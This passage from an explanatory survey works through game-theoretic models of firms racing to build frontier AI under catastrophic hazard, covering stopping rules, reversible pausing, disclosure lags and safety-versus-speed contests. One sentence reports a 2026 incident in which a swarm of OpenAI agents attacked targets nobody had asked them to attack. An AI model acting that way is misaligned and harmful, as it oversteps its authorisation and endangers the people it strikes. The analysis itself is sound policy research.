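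In Fudenberg and Koh's model, all rational firms are alike, so none is almost as stubborn as a committed racer. With only these two types, it can be enough for a firm to see a 9 percent chance that its rival is not a committed racer. If firms' private estimates of the hazard varied continuously, even 90 percent might be too little, depending on how the estimates were spread, which Fudenberg and Koh do not model.

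Talking can help in the arms race model even though no one can enforce a promise. If governments that always arm are rare enough, Baliga and Sjöström find an equilibrium in which an exchange of messages brings the chance of an arms race close to zero. Governments in the middle of the range send a hawkish message, even though every government wants the other not to arm and this message makes the other side more likely to do so. They send it because they care most about matching what the other side does, and the message removes any doubt about what that will be.

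The stopping game with two types has no such middle group. A firm that never intends to stop would still profit if its rival stopped, so it could make the same promise as a rational firm. The rival then could not tell from a promise alone which type of firm it faced.

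## Dangers that persist after development stops, and thresholds nobody can locate

In the model described so far, the danger ends as soon as both firms stop development. This fits disasters caused by the process of building a system, but a completed system can also remain dangerous. For example, Fudenberg and Koh mention that AI could enable someone to build a deadly pathogen. A system that could already do this would still exist after development stopped. In an extension of their model, the hazard rate therefore stays forever at the level it had reached when the last firm stopped.

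### The stopping rule when danger persists

A firm that stops at a hazard of λ now collects its flow profit π only for as long as it survives, which is worth π/(r + λ) instead of π/r. Suppose its rival will not advance, and the firm develops for a further short time h before stopping. Its later profit rises by the fraction Gh, as before, but the permanent hazard rises too, by λ′h, where λ′ is the rate at which the hazard increases with capability. Developing a little longer is worth

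πh + (1 − rh)(1 − λh)(1 + Gh) · π/(r + λ + λ′h).

For a short h, this comes to

π/(r + λ) + (G − λ′/(r + λ))h · π/(r + λ).

The firm therefore continues as long as

G > λ′/(r + λ).

The firm faces the existing hazard whether or not it stops, so the harm from continuing is only the increase in the hazard. The existing hazard now makes the firm more willing to continue, because a firm that is unlikely to survive has less future income to protect.

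Suppose two firms in separate industries both discount at 5 percent a year. Another level of capability would raise each firm's profit by 12 percent and its yearly hazard by one percentage point. The first firm faces a hazard of 1 percent, so each unit of its current profit is worth 1/0.06, or 16.7. Another level would lower that value to 1.12/0.07, or 16.0, so the firm stops. The second firm faces a hazard of 5 percent. Another level would raise its value from 10 to 10.2, so it continues.

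A severe but flat danger that persists after development ends cannot stop a race, because λ′ is zero. In the stationary example of the last two sections, the hazard was a constant 1, and firms that observed each other without delay stopped immediately. If that hazard persists, they never stop. A binding agreement would not help, because stopping together is worth 1/1.1, or 0.91, to each firm, while racing until disaster is worth 1.18.

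Adding the same amount of danger at every level prolongs a race, because it raises the hazard λ but not its rate of increase λ′. In their July draft, Fudenberg and Koh call this a "nothing left to lose" effect. The added danger enters the rule in the same place as the discount rate, so an unavoidable 10 percent hazard has the same effect on the stopping point as raising the discount rate by 10 percentage points. Doubling the hazard at every level makes firms stop sooner, because it also doubles the rate of increase.

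### The contest for a prize again

In the contest for a prize, the hazard at level x was 0.2e^(0.4x) and the discount rate was 0.1, so the right-hand side of the new rule is 0.4λ/(0.1 + λ). The table compares the thresholds from the two rules. In the last column, the persistent hazard is 10 percentage points higher at every level.

| Threshold | Danger ends with development | Danger persists | Persists, with 10 points added |
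|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated | 1.01 | 1.01 | 2.75 |
| Monopoly | 1.91 | 3.00 | 3.66 |
| Frozen-rival | 3.47 | infinite | infinite |

The coordinated threshold stays the same only by coincidence. A coordinated pair's profit grows by 30 percent per level, and with these numbers the pair stops when the hazard reaches 0.3 under both rules. At a discount rate of 5 percent, a coordinated pair facing persistent danger would not start development.

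The frozen-rival threshold becomes infinite because 0.4λ/(0.1 + λ) never exceeds 0.4, however high the hazard, while a tied firm's profit grows by 80 percent per level. With an exponential hazard, the theory guarantees a stop only if a tied firm's profit grows more slowly than the hazard. Persistence can also make firms more cautious. If the hazard grew by 100 percent per level instead of 40, persistent danger would lower the frozen-rival threshold from 1.39 to 0.69.

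Fudenberg and Koh prove only an upper bound for persistent danger, and an infinite bound does not rule out any outcome. In this contest, though, neither firm would ever stop first, because racing on is worth more at every level. If one did stop, its rival would continue for at least another 2.2 levels and take at least 90 percent of the market, and the danger would never end. The next table gives the results, with time measured in the same units as capability.

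| What the firms do | Value to each firm at the outset | Average time until disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Neither develops the technology | 1.67 | 5.0 |
| Both stop at 1.01 | 1.69 | 3.5 |
| Both race until disaster | 1.64 | 2.3 |

When the danger ended with development, stopping together at 1.01 was worth 45 percent more to each firm than the competitive outcome. When the danger persists, stopping together is worth only 3 percent more, so the firms have little reason to negotiate, even though an agreement would extend the time before the disaster by half. People outside the industry might value that delay far more than the firms do.

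A hazard that never fades is an extreme assumption. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* assumes that half of the total hazard at full speed comes from having dangerous systems and half from advancing to stronger ones. In its model, each year of safety research at the usual pace cuts the hazard from existing systems by about 64 percent. If a hazard of 30 percent a year shrank at that pace, the chance of surviving indefinitely would be about 75 percent, so a firm that stopped would again have a future to protect. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh likewise measure danger relative to a rising level of safety.

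### When each firm adds to the danger

The basic model counts only the hazard from the most advanced firm, which would be wrong if each firm could have its own accident. If every active firm adds to the hazard, the ceiling depends on the hazard that one firm creates alone. Fudenberg and Koh do not determine how far below this ceiling the firms stop.

Suppose that, in the original prize contest, one active firm creates the hazard assumed so far and two create twice as much. The ceiling stays at 3.47, and if both firms reached it, the risk of disaster would be 95 percent. But stopping first is now more attractive because it immediately halves the danger. If both firms expect a particular one to stop first, that firm stops at about 2.0 and its rival at about 2.8. The total risk is then about 80 percent, close to the original 78 percent.

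Suppose instead that two active firms each create half of the original hazard. When one stops, the other faces half the danger, so continuing is safer and the ceiling rises to ln(8)/0.4, or 5.2.

In their July draft, Fudenberg and Koh conjectured that this effect could embolden rivals in a richer model, where the hazard depends on every firm's capability and a firm close behind the leader matters almost as much as the leader. The August draft does not prove the conjecture. The effect would disappear if a firm's existing systems stayed just as dangerous after it stopped development, because stopping would not lower the hazard its rival faces.

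Adding laboratories can also lead each one to put less of its computing power into research. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* shows that this can happen when a catastrophe can start at any laboratory and each laboratory brings a fixed hazard of its own. Total risk still rises with the number of laboratories in the paper's calibrated cases.

### What it would help to know

The hazard in the basic model can represent a fixed danger threshold whose location is unknown. If firms knew the threshold, each would stop just short of it without needing to watch its rival, because crossing it would destroy the firm's own profits.

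A good estimate would be nearly as useful. Suppose that danger ends with development and that the danger level is equally likely to lie anywhere in a range w levels wide. Firms entering the range face a hazard of 1/w. Tied firms whose profit grows by 0.8 per level, as in the prize contest, will not enter if w is 1.25 or less. If the range is wider, they can continue until 1.25 levels remain. A coordinated pair, whose profit grows by 0.3 per level, stops with 3.33 levels remaining.

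With a range of five levels, competitors therefore run a risk of up to 75 percent, compared with 33 percent for the pair. Halving the range cuts the risk to 50 percent for competitors and to zero for the pair. Better knowledge of the danger level gradually lowers the competitors' risk, but they need a much more precise estimate than the pair does before they run no risk.

### Experiments with known and uncertain thresholds

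Laboratory experiments on climate cooperation test how people respond to such uncertainty. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, had 400 students in Germany play a game in groups of ten. Each player could contribute up to twenty poker chips to the group, ten that cost €0.10 each and ten that cost €1 each. Every chip contributed paid each group member €0.05. If the group's total fell short of a threshold, each member lost €15. Before contributing, the players proposed a group target and made non-binding pledges.

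Half of the groups knew that the threshold was 150 chips, and 18 of these 20 groups avoided the loss. The other two failed because one player in each gave far less than pledged. The remaining 20 groups knew only that the threshold was equally likely to lie anywhere from 100 to 200. Sixteen of them contributed so little that the loss was certain, and the other four faced a risk of at least 80 percent.

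Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not cause the same harm. When the groups knew the threshold but the loss could be anywhere from €10 to €20, all ten avoided it.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, then varied the width of the range. An expensive chip costs its buyer €0.95 after the €0.05 return. If the range is w chips wide, each chip given within it lowers the chance of losing €15 by 1/w. A chip is therefore worth buying only if 15/w is at least 0.95, so the range can be no wider than about 15.8 chips. In theory, self-interested players give nothing when the range is wider. The experiment had 500 students in 50 groups, with ten groups for each range.

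| Threshold | Groups sure to avoid the loss | Other groups | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | loss certain | 98% |
| 145–155 | 4 of 10 | at least a 30% chance of avoiding it | 80% |
| 140–160 | none | loss certain | 55% |
| 135–165 | none | loss certain | 46% |
| 100–200 | none | loss certain, except for one group with a 7% chance of avoiding it | 18% |

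Cooperation broke down between ranges of 10 and 20 chips, as the theory predicted, although players facing the wider ranges still gave something. The results in the first and last rows match those from 2012, so the two studies probably share those 20 groups and are not fully independent.

A newer experiment tested whether a warning partway through could restore cooperation. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) had 240 people in Australia play a ten-round game in 40 groups of six. Each player started with $40 and could contribute up to $4 a round. If a group's total fell short of the threshold, everyone in it lost 90 percent of their remaining money. After five rounds, some groups received an unexpected warning that narrowed the range of possible thresholds.

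| Threshold | Average chance of avoiding the loss |
|---|---|
| Known to be $120 | 90% |
| Anywhere from $0 to $240 | 42% |
| Same, then narrowed to $84–156 | 38% |
| Same, then narrowed to $108–132 | 61% |

The difference between the first two rows is statistically significant. The narrower warning clearly raised contributions in the second half of the game, but with only ten groups per row, the rise from 42 to 61 percent could be due to chance. Only two of the ten groups given this warning contributed the $132 that would have made them safe.

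Uncertainty looks less destructive in the Australian groups than in the German experiments, partly because of how the ranges were set. When the range starts at zero, every dollar improves a group's chances, but when it runs from 100 to 200 chips, the first 100 chips make no difference. The Australian groups also cooperated more, giving on average about 85 percent of the expected threshold under uncertainty, compared with about half in Germany.

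Real uncertainty may be worse than any of these ranges, because nobody knows the probabilities either. In *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, cooperation suffered most when players did not know how likely each threshold was. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns*, however, notes that other studies found no significant difference.

### From contributing to racing

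The players in these games paid to prevent a disaster that would otherwise happen, whereas firms in a race risk causing one by advancing. A known threshold is therefore easier to handle in a race, because a firm has no reason to cross it, whatever its rival does. In the games, a player who expects the others to give nothing has no reason to give, because no one can reach the threshold alone.

A race with an uncertain threshold is harder than the contribution game in other respects. Nine generous players can make up for a tenth who gives nothing, but no number of cautious firms can make up for one that continues. A player who contributes also gives up at most €11, while a firm that stops may lose most of its customers to its rival. A race is more like a game in which people draw on a shared resource that collapses if they take too much. People also take too much in those games when they do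 not know the threshold, according to *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns*.

In *Climate Games*, Andrews, Delton and Kline (2024) defend such simple games because researchers know exactly which incentives the players face. Outside the laboratory, institutions, laws and social networks also affect what people do, so the success rates of student groups poorly predict those of companies or governments. The effect of the range's width is more likely to carry over, because it follows from a comparison each player makes alone, much as a firm weighs profit growth against the hazard.

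Barrett and Dannenberg also caution that warnings of a climate threshold tend to come when little time is left to cut emissions. A firm may be able to stop development much faster than a country can cut emissions, so a late warning could still help in a race between firms. It would help much less if the systems already built remained dangerous.

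## Pausing that can be reversed while safety research catches up

A system that stays dangerous after development stops is less of a problem if safety research continues and eventually makes it safe. Firms could then pause until the research caught up, then resume. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh ask when profit-seeking firms would do this without a government forcing them to. The proposal behind their model, from Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), is that companies would take enough time to make their AI models safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. Amodei does not mean a halt to training or to technical progress.

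In the model, each of two firms chooses a development speed at every moment, from zero (pausing) to one level per unit of time (racing), so a firm can reverse a pause whenever it likes. A safety level, representing the state of safety research or society's preparedness, rises at a constant speed g, slower than a racing firm. There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the safety level. Once the frontier is above it, the hazard depends on the distance between them, and a pause does not end the danger until the safety level catches up. The hazard can jump as soon as the frontier crosses the safety level and can keep rising with distance, but not at an accelerating rate, which rules out the exponential hazard in the contest for a prize.

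Flow profit has the same exponential form as in the section on monitoring. It grows at rate α with a firm's own progress and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. The examples below mostly use one of Fudenberg and Koh's sets of numbers, with α = 2, β = 1, a safety speed g = 0.5 and a discount rate r = 3. These rates are large because the unit of time is long. If the unit is ten years, racing raises a firm's own profit by 20 percent a year, a racing rival reduces it by 10 percent a year, and the discount rate is 30 percent a year.

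### What racing and pacing are worth

Suppose both firms are exactly at the safety level and current profit is 1. If both pace, they advance at speed 0.5, the same speed as safety. Their profit grows at 0.5, there is no danger, and each firm is worth 1/(3 − 0.5), or 0.400. If both race, profit grows at 1 but the firms face a hazard λ, so each is worth 1/(2 + λ), which is 0.345 when λ is 0.9.

The hazard may rise during a race, so Fudenberg and Koh summarise it in one number, the effective hazard. This is the constant hazard that would make racing from the safety level worth the same to the firms. If R is the value of racing,

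effective hazard = 1/R − (r − α + β).

In one of the paper's examples, the hazard starts at zero and rises by about 6.4 for every level above safety. After one unit of time, racing firms are half a level above safety and face a hazard of 3.2. The effective hazard is only 0.9, because the firms earn most of their discounted profit early in the race, when the hazard is lower. Effective hazard therefore measures how much the danger costs the firms, not how likely a disaster is. The chance of disaster within one unit of time is 80 percent, compared with 59 percent at a constant hazard of 0.9.

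The table shows a firm's payoff if each firm had to choose its speed once and for all, with a constant hazard above the safety level.

| Hazard | Both pace | Firm races, rival paces | Firm paces, rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.400 | 0.571 | 0.308 | 0.444 |
| 0.9 | 0.400 | 0.417 | 0.256 | 0.345 |
| 1.5 | 0.400 | 0.333 | 0.222 | 0.286 |

At a hazard of 0.25, both firms prefer a race. At 0.9 they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and at 1.5 they are in an assurance game, where each wants to do what its rival does. Firms that can watch each other and change speed have better options, especially at 0.9.

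### Three ranges of hazard

Most of the paper's results concern equilibria in which a firm's speed depends only on the current state, meaning the two capabilities and the safety level, and not on how the firms got there. Two cutoffs determine what is possible:

lower cutoff = (1 − g)(α − β) = 0.5,

upper cutoff = (1 − g)α = 1.0.

Racing covers 1 − g more levels per unit of time than pacing. Each extra level raises log profit by α − β if the rival keeps up, and by α if the rival's progress will be the same either way. The coordinated threshold likewise came from comparing the hazard with joint profit growth, and the frozen-rival threshold from comparing it with own profit growth.

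When the effective hazard is below 0.5, racing is an equilibrium, but permanent pacing from the safety level is not. Either firm could race from that level and be sure of at least the value of a joint race, which is more than it would get from pacing.

Between 0.5 and 1.0, both racing and pacing are equilibria. In the pacing equilibrium, when two firms are level with each other and with safety research, they advance at the speed of that research. A firm that falls behind races until it catches up. A firm that breaks away cannot build a lead, because its rival immediately sees it and can develop just as fast. The firm would get 0.417 only if its rival did not respond, and it gets at most 0.345 when the rival keeps up, so it prefers to keep pacing.

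In the racing equilibrium, each firm expects the other to race whatever happens. A firm that slowed down alone would lose profit without lowering the danger, so neither firm slows down and disaster is certain eventually, even though the same two firms facing the same hazard could have stayed safe forever.

Carlsmith argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that expectations can also decide the outcome between countries. In one example, a country puts the risk of human extinction at 50 percent if it builds superintelligent AI first, 60 percent if its rival does, and 10 percent if neither rushes. The country has a strong reason to rush if it expects its rival to rush, but may well prefer to hold back otherwise. Assuming that the rival will never cooperate can therefore be self-fulfilling.

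Above 1.0, pacing remains an equilibrium, but racing in every situation does not, because a firm that is ahead and at the safety level would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did. Fudenberg and Koh's theorem shows that a plan to always race is no longer credible in this range, but it does not rule out equilibria other than pacing.

In the middle range, firms benefit from being able to resume. In Fudenberg and Koh's earlier model, where stopping was final, firms in the corresponding range kept racing, though both would have preferred to stop. A firm that can resume can respond if its rival breaks the pause, so the rival has less reason to break it.

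When the hazard above the safety level is constant, faster safety research lowers both cutoffs, from 0.75 and 1.5 at a safety speed of 0.25 to 0.1 and 0.2 at a speed of 0.9. The discount rate doesn't affect them. If the hazard instead starts at zero and rises in proportion to distance, patience helps pacing because patient firms care more about the high hazards late in a race.

Faster safety research also helps less in that case. At a safety speed of 0.5, pacing is an equilibrium if the hazard rises by at least 2.9 per level, and racing is one if the hazard rises by at most about 7.5. As safety research approaches the speed of a racing firm, these limits fall only to 2 and 4. Firms that race slightly faster than safety advances gain little, but they also rise above the safety level so slowly that they face little danger for a long time. Racing can therefore remain an equilibrium even when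 safety research moves almost as fast as development can.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, more danger always favours pacing. Tan, in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, finds the opposite in a race to deploy first, where a more harmful catastrophe widens the range of conditions under which firms deploy at an expected loss. The harm falls on both players and cancels out of the comparison that decides when each one moves. It does not cancel in Fudenberg and Koh's model, because a firm that holds back can keep the frontier lower, provided its rival holds back too.

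### When one firm is ahead

A leader at the safety level can pace while its rival catches up. At a safety speed of 0.5, the rival closes half a level per unit of time. If both then pace together, a leader with a lead of G gets

1/3 + (0.400 − 1/3)e^(−6G)

for each unit of its current profit. With a lead of 0.1 that comes to 0.370, which beats the 0.345 from racing. If the rival would go on racing after it caught up, slowing down would be worth only 0.340, and the leader would do better to race from the start. Its decision depends on what it expects to happen when the two firms meet.

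A long lead makes pacing harder because the leader's advantage shrinks for longer before the two firms settle into pacing together. At a constant hazard of 0.9, the leader prefers to race forever if its lead exceeds about 0.29 levels. At a hazard of 0.6, the limit is only 0.04 levels, and when the hazard is above the upper cutoff, there is no limit on the lead. The follower always races in the pacing equilibrium, since progress behind the frontier adds no danger and a smaller gap makes the leader more willing to wait.

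Both firms may already be above the safety level when they consider pacing. At a hazard of 0.9, tied firms pause only if they are within about 0.062 levels of the safety level, which means a pause of at most 0.124 time units, or 15 months if a unit is ten years. From any greater distance they race until disaster. Two firms under a binding agreement to move together would make the same choice, so the racing is not a failure of cooperation. They would probably not survive a long wait, and they would lose growth in the meantime.

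As the hazard increases, the longest pause that tied firms will accept rises to about 0.34 time units at a hazard between 4 and 5, then falls because waiting itself becomes so dangerous. For firms like these, pacing has to start before the frontier gets far ahead of safety.

A leader whose technology is already above the safety level sometimes races briefly before it pauses. Fudenberg and Koh's example has a safety speed of 0.9 and a hazard that rises by 4.8 per level. The danger is still small near the safety level, and the leader keeps its lead while both firms race, so it enjoys that lead a little longer and stops once the rising hazard outweighs the benefit. Its rival catches up, both wait for safety, and then they pace together. This never happens with a constant hazard, because a leader that is ever going to pause does best to pause immediately.

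### The threat of renewed racing

Firms can also base their speed on what has happened before. In the simplest such plan, which game theorists call a grim trigger, each firm paces as long as both always have, and races forever after either departs from pacing. Fudenberg and Koh prove that if the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, the threat of racing can sustain permanent pacing exactly when pacing is worth at least as much to each firm as racing. The result holds for many profit functions besides the exponential one.

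The threat is credible because racing is itself an equilibrium at these hazards, so a firm that expects its rival to race is willing to race too. At a hazard of 0.9, a firm that broke away would lose about 14 percent of its value.

It is also a harsh threat, because one slip sets off a race that ends in disaster after 1.1 time units on average, and nothing the firms do afterwards will stop it. The pacing equilibrium described earlier is less harsh. A follower races only until it catches up, and the firms then resume pacing if they are still close enough to the safety level. The difference would matter to companies that sometimes misjudge each other's progress, which firms in the basic model never do.

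More elaborate plans can bring both firms more profit than pacing. Fudenberg and Koh construct an equilibrium in which the firms take turns, one racing while the other waits, and both race if either departs from the plan. This works only if the profit of a firm racing alone grows faster than discounting and danger together reduce its value (r + λ < α). The numbers used here don't meet that condition. The first firm to race goes above the safety level, which exposes both firms to a danger that pacing would avoid. The agreement the firms would most prefer may therefore be unsafe.

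With such plans allowed, how much can one say about every equilibrium? Fudenberg and Koh have a result for low hazards and another for high ones, both for firms that start level with each other and with safety. If the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff, every subgame-perfect equilibrium is an endless race, provided that

r + effective hazard > (α² + β²)/(α − β).

The right-hand side is 5 in the example, so a discount rate of 3 is too low for the theorem to apply. The condition ensures that racing brings the two firms at least as much in total as any other arrangement. With less discounting, they might get more in total by letting one firm build up a long lead.

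For higher hazards, the proof starts from what a firm can secure by pausing. Its rival is then alone at the frontier and can wait for safety. The rival also wants to survive, and whatever protects it from disaster protects the firm that paused, so the pausing firm is guaranteed a minimum payoff. Knowing that minimum, the rival can secure a little more by pausing at an earlier stage, and the same reasoning repeats for each earlier stage back to the start. No equilibrium can then be so dangerous that the firms would get less than the minimum, which limits the chance of disaster by any given date.

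The theorem requires a discount rate above α and a safety speed above 0.5. Even then, it can be weak. If the safety speed is 0.9 and the other numbers stay the same, the upper cutoff is 0.2, but the guaranteed minimum exceeds the value of racing only when a constant hazard is above about 14. At lower hazards, the theorem does not rule out an endless race.

### The lag between building a model and releasing it

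So far each firm has known exactly how advanced the other is. Fudenberg and Koh then add a fixed lag L between building a model and releasing it, to allow for models that companies are still using only internally. Only the released model earns profit, creates danger and is visible to the rival.

A firm can now race in secret for a time L before its rival sees the first sign. By then it has a lead of (1 − g)L, which the rival can never close if both race from then on. To find out whether this pays, start the clock when the first secretly built model comes out, because nothing the firm does now affects its profit before that. For a time L, the firm sells ever better models against a rival whose released models still follow the safety level. Its profit grows at α − βg, or 1.5, so with discounting and danger its income shrinks at 1.5 + λ. After that, the rival's faster progress begins to reach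 the market and the income shrinks at 2 + λ. With a constant hazard, secret racing is worth

(1 − e^(−(1.5 + λ)L))/(1.5 + λ) + e^(−(1.5 + λ)L)/(2 + λ).

This increases with the lag. At a hazard of 0.9 it is 0.345 with no lag, 0.377 with a lag of 0.25, and 0.410 with a lag of 1. Pacing is worth 0.400 throughout. Setting the two equal gives the longest lag at which pacing survives:

longest lag = ln[1.25/((2 + λ)(1 − λ))] / (1.5 + λ).

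| Hazard | Longest lag | Same, if a time unit is ten years | Lead gained during that lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | none | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 | 11 months | 0.04 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 2.0 years | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 | 3.5 years | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 6.1 years | 0.30 |
| 1.0 or more | any | any | no limit |

How soon firms learn of each other's progress matters only when the hazard is between 0.5 and 1.0, and it matters most near the lower end of that range. Below 0.5, firms would not pace even if they saw each other's progress immediately. From 1.0 upwards, a firm would not benefit from racing even if its rival never responded. The years in the table depend entirely on the assumed time unit. In an industry where growth, danger and discounting were all ten times faster, a hazard corresponding to 0.6 would allow a lag of about one month.

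Safety research and disclosure can partly substitute for each other. At a hazard of 0.6, raising the speed of safety from 0.5 to 0.6 triples the longest lag, from 0.09 to 0.28.

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before release, for instance through evaluators who work inside the company. Amodei proposes such evaluators, names the testing organisation METR as an example, and has committed Anthropic to admitting them. Under his plan, they would check safety practices, report incidents and help assess whether models and training processes are safe. To shorten the lag in Fudenberg and Koh's model, they would also have to let rivals know how far the company had got.

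*Could internal model transparency tame the AI race*, an essay on the same problem, goes further and proposes that any laboratory that uses a new model internally must also offer it to researchers at rival laboratories. No laboratory could then keep a secret lead in models or use its best model to outpace rivals in research. The essay concedes that laboratories might offer weakened versions, that regulators lack the skill to check for this, and that lagging firms would rejoin the race. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, that last effect would help, because a follower adds no danger and a leader with a small lead is more willing to pace. The essay treats it as a drawback because a slowdown is harder to arrange among more laboratories, which a model with two firms cannot capture.

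Disclosure makes pacing possible but does not guarantee it. Joint racing remains an equilibrium however short the lag and whatever the hazard, because a firm cannot reduce the danger by slowing down if an equally matched rival will race regardless. Fudenberg and Koh prove this for Nash equilibrium, which is weaker than subgame perfection because it allows threats that a firm would never carry out. These threats are why joint racing can remain an equilibrium here even when the hazard is above 1.0.

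The assumption that danger begins only at release is doubtful. In a 2026 incident that Amodei discusses, a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. The essay on transparency notes that the model behind the attacks was for internal research only. If unreleased models are dangerous, racing in secret is less tempting, because the danger comes before the extra profit. It is also more harmful, because a disaster can happen before the rival has a chance to respond.

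Delaying the use of new models in research, rather than the news about them, could also help. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) discusses Amodei's later proposal that a company wait, initially for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to improve its successors. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, this resembles a lower top speed. If a regulator could limit both firms to a speed of 0.75 while safety still advanced at 0.5, racing would outpace safety by only half as much. With a constant hazard, both cutoffs would also halve, to 0.25 and 0.5. At a hazard of 0.6, racing in every situation would then no longer be an equilibrium.

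### If safety research needs the frontier

In the model, safety advances at a fixed speed whatever the firms do. Amodei's case for pacing suggests that its speed depends partly on the AI they have built. Amodei argues that a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense because the AI systems of the time were too weak to show the behaviour that worries researchers now, whereas current systems can teach researchers a lot about what can go wrong. Carlsmith likewise wants any restraint to leave room for research on real AI systems, including research done by AI.

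Slowing the frontier may also slow safety research. Suppose safety advances at 0.5 when the frontier moves at full speed, at 0.25 when it stands still, and proportionally in between. Firms that keep level with safety then move at a speed of one third instead of one half. Pacing is worth 0.375 instead of 0.400, and it beats a joint race only if the hazard exceeds 0.67. Firms that are ahead of safety and have to pause also wait twice as long, because safety advances at half the speed while they do. Slowing the frontier could instead speed up safety if companies moved researchers and computers from building stronger models to making existing ones safe.

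Safety research might also be too far behind. Lifland, writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, doubts that a year or two is enough to learn with high confidence how to make superintelligent AI safe, and expects that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown. On the ten-year scale, tied firms facing a hazard of 0.9 would pause for at most 15 months. If Lifland is right, firms with these payoffs would not wait, although a government that counted lives as well as profits might make them. Fudenberg and Koh point out that any concern for losses outside the industry would make pacing easier to sustain.

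### Other firms, and the cost of development

The two firms in the model are equally fast and earn profits in the same way. Lifland's main objection to a purely American slowdown is that the United States' lead over China is far too short. A competitor outside the agreement that always races will eventually set the frontier, and the others can then no longer keep the world safe by pacing their own development.

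Until then, a leader can use up its lead on safety, which Carlsmith calls burning a lead. Against a rival that never slows down, the leader benefits from this only if the hazard is above the upper cutoff. At a hazard of 1.5, a leader half a level ahead would pace and gain one unit of time without danger, but at 0.9 it would race immediately. Carlsmith also expects decades of restraint to be hard to sustain because so many actors could develop AI unsafely and members of an agreement could withdraw, for instance after a change of government.

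Development has no direct cost in the model, though in reality it is very expensive. A cost that rises with speed favours pacing. If racing used up 20 percent of current profit and pacing half as much, the hazard above which two firms would rather pace together than race together would fall from 0.5 to 0.22. The threat of renewed racing would still be credible at a hazard of 0.9, because a firm whose rival raced would get 0.276 by racing too, but only 0.231 by continuing to pace and falling behind.

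A company that has borrowed to build data centres must repay its lenders even if it does not use the computers at full speed. If its current models do not earn enough to cover the payments, it may be unable to wait for safety research, even when waiting would be more valuable.

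## Races in which firms trade safety for speed

In the models so far, a firm could reduce the danger only by slowing down or stopping. But a developer can also choose how carefully to build a system of a given capability. Testing, security and oversight use people, computers and time that could otherwise help it finish first. In another group of models, competitors race for a fixed prize, and each decides once how careful to be. The results of these models seem to contradict the earlier results about transparency, and they differ on whether more rivals make a race more dangerous.

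### A race between teams of unequal capability

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) describes several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

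A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − E, where E is enmity. If E is 0, the team does not care who wins. If E is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

A team that drops all precautions gains one point. If µ is 4, one point is only a quarter of the range of capabilities, so skill usually decides the race. If µ is 0.5, a team without precautions beats any fully safe team, however skilled. A lone team would choose complete safety because it has nobody to beat, but the monopolist in *Racing to Ruin* still takes risks because its profit depends on advancing the technology.

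Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues defend this assumption by pointing out that AI developers know what resources they have but not how hard the problem is. All n teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth sE, so the team gains sEε/µ. The cost is an extra chance ε of disaster if it wins, or ε/n overall. The gain equals the cost when

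s = µ/(nE),

and the teams are completely safe if this is 1 or more. With more teams, each is less likely to win and therefore less likely to suffer the consequences of its own carelessness. The gain from cutting corners does not shrink in the same way, so safety falls.

If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses a safety level of x/(1 + (n − 1)E), up to a maximum of 1, so less capable teams take greater risks.

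If all capabilities are public, only the leader's advantage Δ over the second team matters. When the leader chooses safety level s, the second team can win only by choosing a level below s − Δ. Winning would then be worth at most s − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − E)s, where E is the enmity between teams. The second team has no reason to undercut the leader as long as s is at most Δ/E, so the leader chooses Δ/E, or 1 if Δ/E is greater than 1. At an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70 percent risk of disaster.

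The table shows the chance of disaster from these formulas.

| Teams | Enmity | µ | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 5% | 12% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 4% | 27% |

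Lower enmity between teams reduces the risk because losing to a rival matters less. Adding teams usually raises the risk, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

The teams are safest when they know no one's capability, including their own. If each team knows only its own, a disaster requires a weak winner, so every team must be weak, and the chance of that falls in proportion to 1/µⁿ as µ rises. If all capabilities are public, it is enough for the top two teams to be close, however skilled they are, and the chance of that falls only in proportion to 1/µ. Publishing capabilities therefore does the most harm in races between skilled teams. It can help when µ and enmity are low, because a leader that knows it is well ahead can be careful and still win.

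Armstrong and colleagues recommend merging teams, sharing technology and building trust. They concede that secrecy about capabilities, which sometimes makes the race safer in their model, can make trust harder to build.

### When a small lead does not guarantee victory

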